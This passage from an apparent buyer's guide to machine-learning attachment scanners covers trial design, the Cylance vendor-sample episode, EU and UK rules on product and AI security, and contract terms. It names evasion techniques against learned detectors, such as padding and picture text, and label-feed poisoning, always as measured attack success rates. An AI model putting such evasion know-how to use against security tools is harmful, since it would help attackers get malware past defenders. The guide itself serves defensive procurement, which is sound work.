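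If the company's own samples all come from its quarantine folder, its current scanner will get a perfect score because it has already caught every one of them. Adding malicious files that employees reported after delivery reduces this bias.

When several products compete, each should get the same files on the same day, and each vendor should confirm its product's settings in writing beforehand. In *Thoughts on Comparative Testing* (2016), Sophos complained about how Cylance had set up the Sophos product for demonstrations in which Cylance's product beat its rivals. Sophos was criticizing a competitor, but written settings would have let the audience judge the complaint.

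Most buyers can manage only a small trial. John Shaw, a product manager at Sophos, told SecurityWeek that it is close to impossible for one customer to run a realistic test that is also statistically significant. Sixty files are indeed too few to establish which of two good products is better, but a small trial can show that a vendor's claim is wrong. Suppose the vendor says that padding succeeds 5% of the time, and the buyer gets 8 of 40 padded files past the product under the same rules. If the claim were true for files like these, a result that bad would happen less than once in a thousand trials. The vendor would then have to explain the difference, which may have an innocent cause, such as a different kind of PDF.

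### Samples from the vendor

Vendors sometimes offer to supply the malware for a trial, which helps buyers who have none. The best-known warning against accepting this offer comes from Cylance's sales demonstrations, two years before its product was bypassed.

In April 2017 the news site Ars Technica reported on an engineer who had tested several products with 48 files from Cylance. According to SecurityWeek, Cylance's product detected all 48 and its competitors fewer. The engineer, Ars Technica and independent researchers examined nine files that had made him suspicious and found malware in only two of them.

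Seven of the 48 files were harmless, so a competing product that correctly flagged only the other 41 would have scored 85%. Cylance scored 100% because it also flagged the seven harmless files.

Cylance's false positive rate in this set was seven out of seven, because the product flagged every harmless file. SecurityWeek puts the rate at about 14.6%, but it divided seven by 48, the total number of alerts, which gives the share of alerts that were wrong. Neither figure is a good guide to ordinary use, because the seven files weren't ordinary documents.

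Cylance's *The Truth on Broken Samples* (2017) admits that the company handed out broken files but says it was an accident. Cylance had downloaded malware that at least ten antivirus engines recognised, then run it through automatic packing tools so that rivals couldn't identify it by its hash. The packing sometimes broke the malware. Cylance said it had since switched to starting with malware that worked, disguising it with tools criminals use, and checking that it still ran.

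This explanation is plausible, and most of its critics in the press were competitors. Vikram Phatak, the head of NSS Labs, told SecurityWeek that the execution seemed to have been a problem but the approach was fine. Cylance also had a point about known malware, which any product can catch from a list.

Working samples would still have been weak evidence. A vendor could make 500 of them, test them on its own product and its rivals', and give the buyer the 48 that only its own product caught. The comparison would be worthless even though every file was real malware. Nobody has shown that Cylance did this, but a buyer who receives 48 files can't tell how many the vendor threw away. Even an honest vendor will tend to choose disguises it has already thought of, and so has probably trained its model to recognise.

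The vendor Cylance told buyers to collect samples from many places and run them on an unprotected machine first. Some malware will not run on a virtual machine, so a file that does nothing there may still be dangerous. Mike Viscuso, of the competing firm Carbon Black, added that buyers should test more than disguised programs, since attackers also use documents, scripts and the tools built into the operating system.

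Vendor samples are fine for checking that somebody has installed the product correctly. They shouldn't count towards the score.

### What law and official guidance require

Some of the European and British rules described here create duties that a buyer can use, but none requires a vendor to publish how often attackers can evade its detector.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, including by foreign companies. *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* contain its basic requirements, which include security that suits the risks and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when the product goes on sale. The act came into force in December 2024. Under its original timetable, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours, and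 most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. These duties did not yet apply in 2025, which explains why none of the 14 vendors in the Tyrol review claimed compliance that year.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts antivirus software in its first class of "important" products. *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the class depends on a product's core function, so a mail server that also scans attachments doesn't count as antivirus software. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025), which took effect on 21 December 2025, gives the technical description of each category. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act Commission clarifies important and critical product categories* notes that the category determines how a manufacturer must demonstrate compliance. Manufacturers of first-class products can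 assess their own products if they fully apply recognised standards; otherwise they need an outside body. Intrusion detection systems are in the second class and always need outside assessment. A scanner that exists only as an online service may fall outside the act, so the company should ask its vendor which category, if any, applies.

The act has no specific rule on whether evading a detector exploits a "vulnerability". The term can't sensibly cover every missed file, because then nobody could sell a detector. A repeatable bypass is a stronger candidate. The CERT Coordination Center issued a vulnerability note about the Cylance bypass, and the US vulnerability database has an entry for Proofpoint's leaked scores. Until a regulator or court settles the question, a buyer should define a reportable bypass in its contract.

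The EU's AI Act is closer to the subject but covers few of these products. Its Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and names data poisoning and model evasion among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. But it applies only to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of critical infrastructure, but the act's introduction says that components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components, so Article 15 normally wouldn't cover an attachment scanner. It might cover a tool that monitors employees and helps managers judge their behaviour, because of the act's rules on employment. The requirements for most high-risk uses were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

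DSIT (2025), the British government department for science and technology, announced a voluntary code for AI cyber security on 31 January 2025. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* sets out the plan to turn it into an international standard through ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI (2026) announced the resulting standard, EN 304 223, on 14 January 2026. It sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, and addresses risks including poisoning and indirect prompt injection. techUK expected the British code to change soon to match it (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, 2026).

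*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025) covers systems built on deep neural networks, so a vendor could apply it to a learned scanner. The standard isn't law, and its Estonian catalogue entry lists "None" under related directives or regulations. A vendor that follows it has probably thought about poisoning, but a buyer still needs the measured attack success rates.

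Several official guides can help a buyer write its questions:

- The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025. It intends the risks listed there to inform buyers' questions to vendors, and links them to the NIST taxonomy where it can. A buyer can therefore use the same identifiers in a questionnaire as in its capability list.
- The NCSC has guidance for buyers of "intelligent" security tools, which the law firm CMS has summarised. Buyers should ask whether the tool will improve security overall, whether it fails safely, and what they will do when it is unavailable.
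- The NCSC's machine learning principles address the people who develop and run such systems. The NCSC says that they aren't a checklist or a way of grading a system, so a vendor's claim to "comply" with them means little.
- A separate British code covers software security in general. Crowell & Moring's *AI and Cybersecurity Under the Spotlight* describes a self-assessment form that vendors can give their customers, and plans for a certification scheme.

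### Terms for the contract

What a vendor says during the sale may not be binding once the buyer signs. CrowdStrike's terms replace all earlier proposals and communications and exclude conditions that a customer adds through an online purchasing portal. Under terms like these, an answer to a buyer's questionnaire has no contractual force unless both sides put it into the agreement. The company should attach the vendor's capability list and test results to the agreement and add a few duties. The periods below are suggestions for the attachment scanner.

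- **Updates.** The vendor gives ten days' notice before it redesigns the model or changes the default threshold. For routine monthly updates, it sends the regression results for the "must resist" capabilities on the day of release. An emergency update can go out at once, with an explanation within 24 hours.
- **Bypasses.** The vendor tells the company within 72 hours when it confirms a repeatable bypass. The contract defines this as a change that gets at least 20% of previously blocked files through, so that the vendor doesn't have to report every missed invoice.
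- **Repairs.** The clock starts when somebody reports the bypass. The vendor provides a temporary measure within three days and a full repair within thirty. The repair is complete when new variants of the attack succeed no more often than the agreed limit.
- **Retests.** The vendor repeats the tests after each repair and once a year, using some files it hasn't seen. The company may run its own tests under agreed rules and share the results with its advisers.

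The vendor will probably resist fixed repair times, since retraining a model can create new problems and a rushed repair might fail the release gate. A fair compromise is to keep the three-day limit for a temporary measure and let the vendor extend the thirty-day limit if it explains why.

The contract also needs a realistic penalty. Under CrowdStrike's terms, a customer whose product doesn't work as documented is entitled to a fix or workaround, or to end the licence and get a refund of the unused part of its fee. CrowdStrike's liability is mostly limited to the fees for that product. A buyer is unlikely to persuade a large vendor to pay for the damage from a missed phishing email. The right to leave with a refund after two missed repair deadlines is easier to get and gives the vendor a reason to meet them.

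### Two vendor statements

The first invented statement would look good in a brochure.

| The vendor writes | Comment |
|---|---|
| "Our AI engine resists adversarial attacks." | Which ones? There is no attacker, change or budget here. |
| "It stopped 99.7% of evasive threats in testing." | The sample count, date and false positive rate are missing. The model may have trained on the same files. |
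| "An independent laboratory rated us 100%." | This is probably a test with unmodified malware. Ask for the laboratory's name and the full report. |
| "Our models learn continuously, so we stay ahead of attackers." | Retraining helps against drift but can also undo robustness or bring in poisoned data. Ask for regression results. |
| "We are ISO 27001 certified and follow the UK's AI security code." | Both are welcome. Neither measures evasion. |

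The second is less attractive and much more useful.

| The vendor writes | Comment |
|---|---|
| "We tested version 8.3 in November 2026 at its default threshold, which wrongly blocked 24 of 30,000 harmless attachments." | Good. The company can check the version and setting, and the false positive rate is 0.08%. |
| "We used 300 malicious PDFs from 41 campaigns, all newer than the training data. The scanner blocked 273 of them unmodified." | Good. It missed 27 before anyone attacked it, and the vendor says so. |
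| "With fifty attempts per file and no access to scores, padding got 19 of the 273 through, and picture text got 41 through." | Good. The rates are 7% and 15%. Counting the original 27, an attacker using pictures would get about 23% of all 300 files through. |
| "Our own staff wrote the attacks. An outside laboratory repeated them on 60 of the blocked files, and 5 and 10 got through." | Fairly good. The results agree, but the laboratory used the vendor's attacks. Ask whether it tried any of its own. |
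| "We did not test removed wording, disguised file types or poisoning of our label feed." | Very useful. The company has all three on its list and must test them or find another defence. |
| "Customers reported four repeatable bypasses in the past year. We repaired three, in 2, 6 and 19 days. The fourth has been open for 33 days." | Honest. Ask what the fourth one is and what customers should do in the meantime. |

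An adequate statement can describe a product that the company shouldn't buy. If the company can't accept a 15% success rate for picture text, it should choose another product or pay for a second scanner that reads pictures better. The first vendor's product might be better or worse, but the company can't tell from what that vendor wrote.

### Buying with little leverage

A firm with thirty employees can't negotiate repair times with a multinational and may have to accept the standard contract, but it can still email three questions: which attacks do you test, what were the latest results, and what don't you cover? A vendor with a release gate can answer them in an afternoon. If two products cost about the same and only one vendor answers, that is a good reason to prefer that vendor's product.

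Small buyers can also share the work. Businesses kept asking their chamber of commerce about security vendors, so it commissioned the Tyrol review for all of them. A trade association could do the same with an evasion test, provided the vendors let it share the results. A company that buys through a managed service provider, which runs security products for many clients, can ask the provider to question the vendor, since a vendor will listen more carefully to a customer buying ten thousand licences.

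Otherwise, a small firm should sign a one-year contract instead of a three-year one and take precautions that don't depend on the vendor. It can scan attachments from trusted senders too, confirm changes to bank details by telephone, and use a sign-in method that a fake page can't copy, so that a stolen password is of little use even when the PDF gets through.
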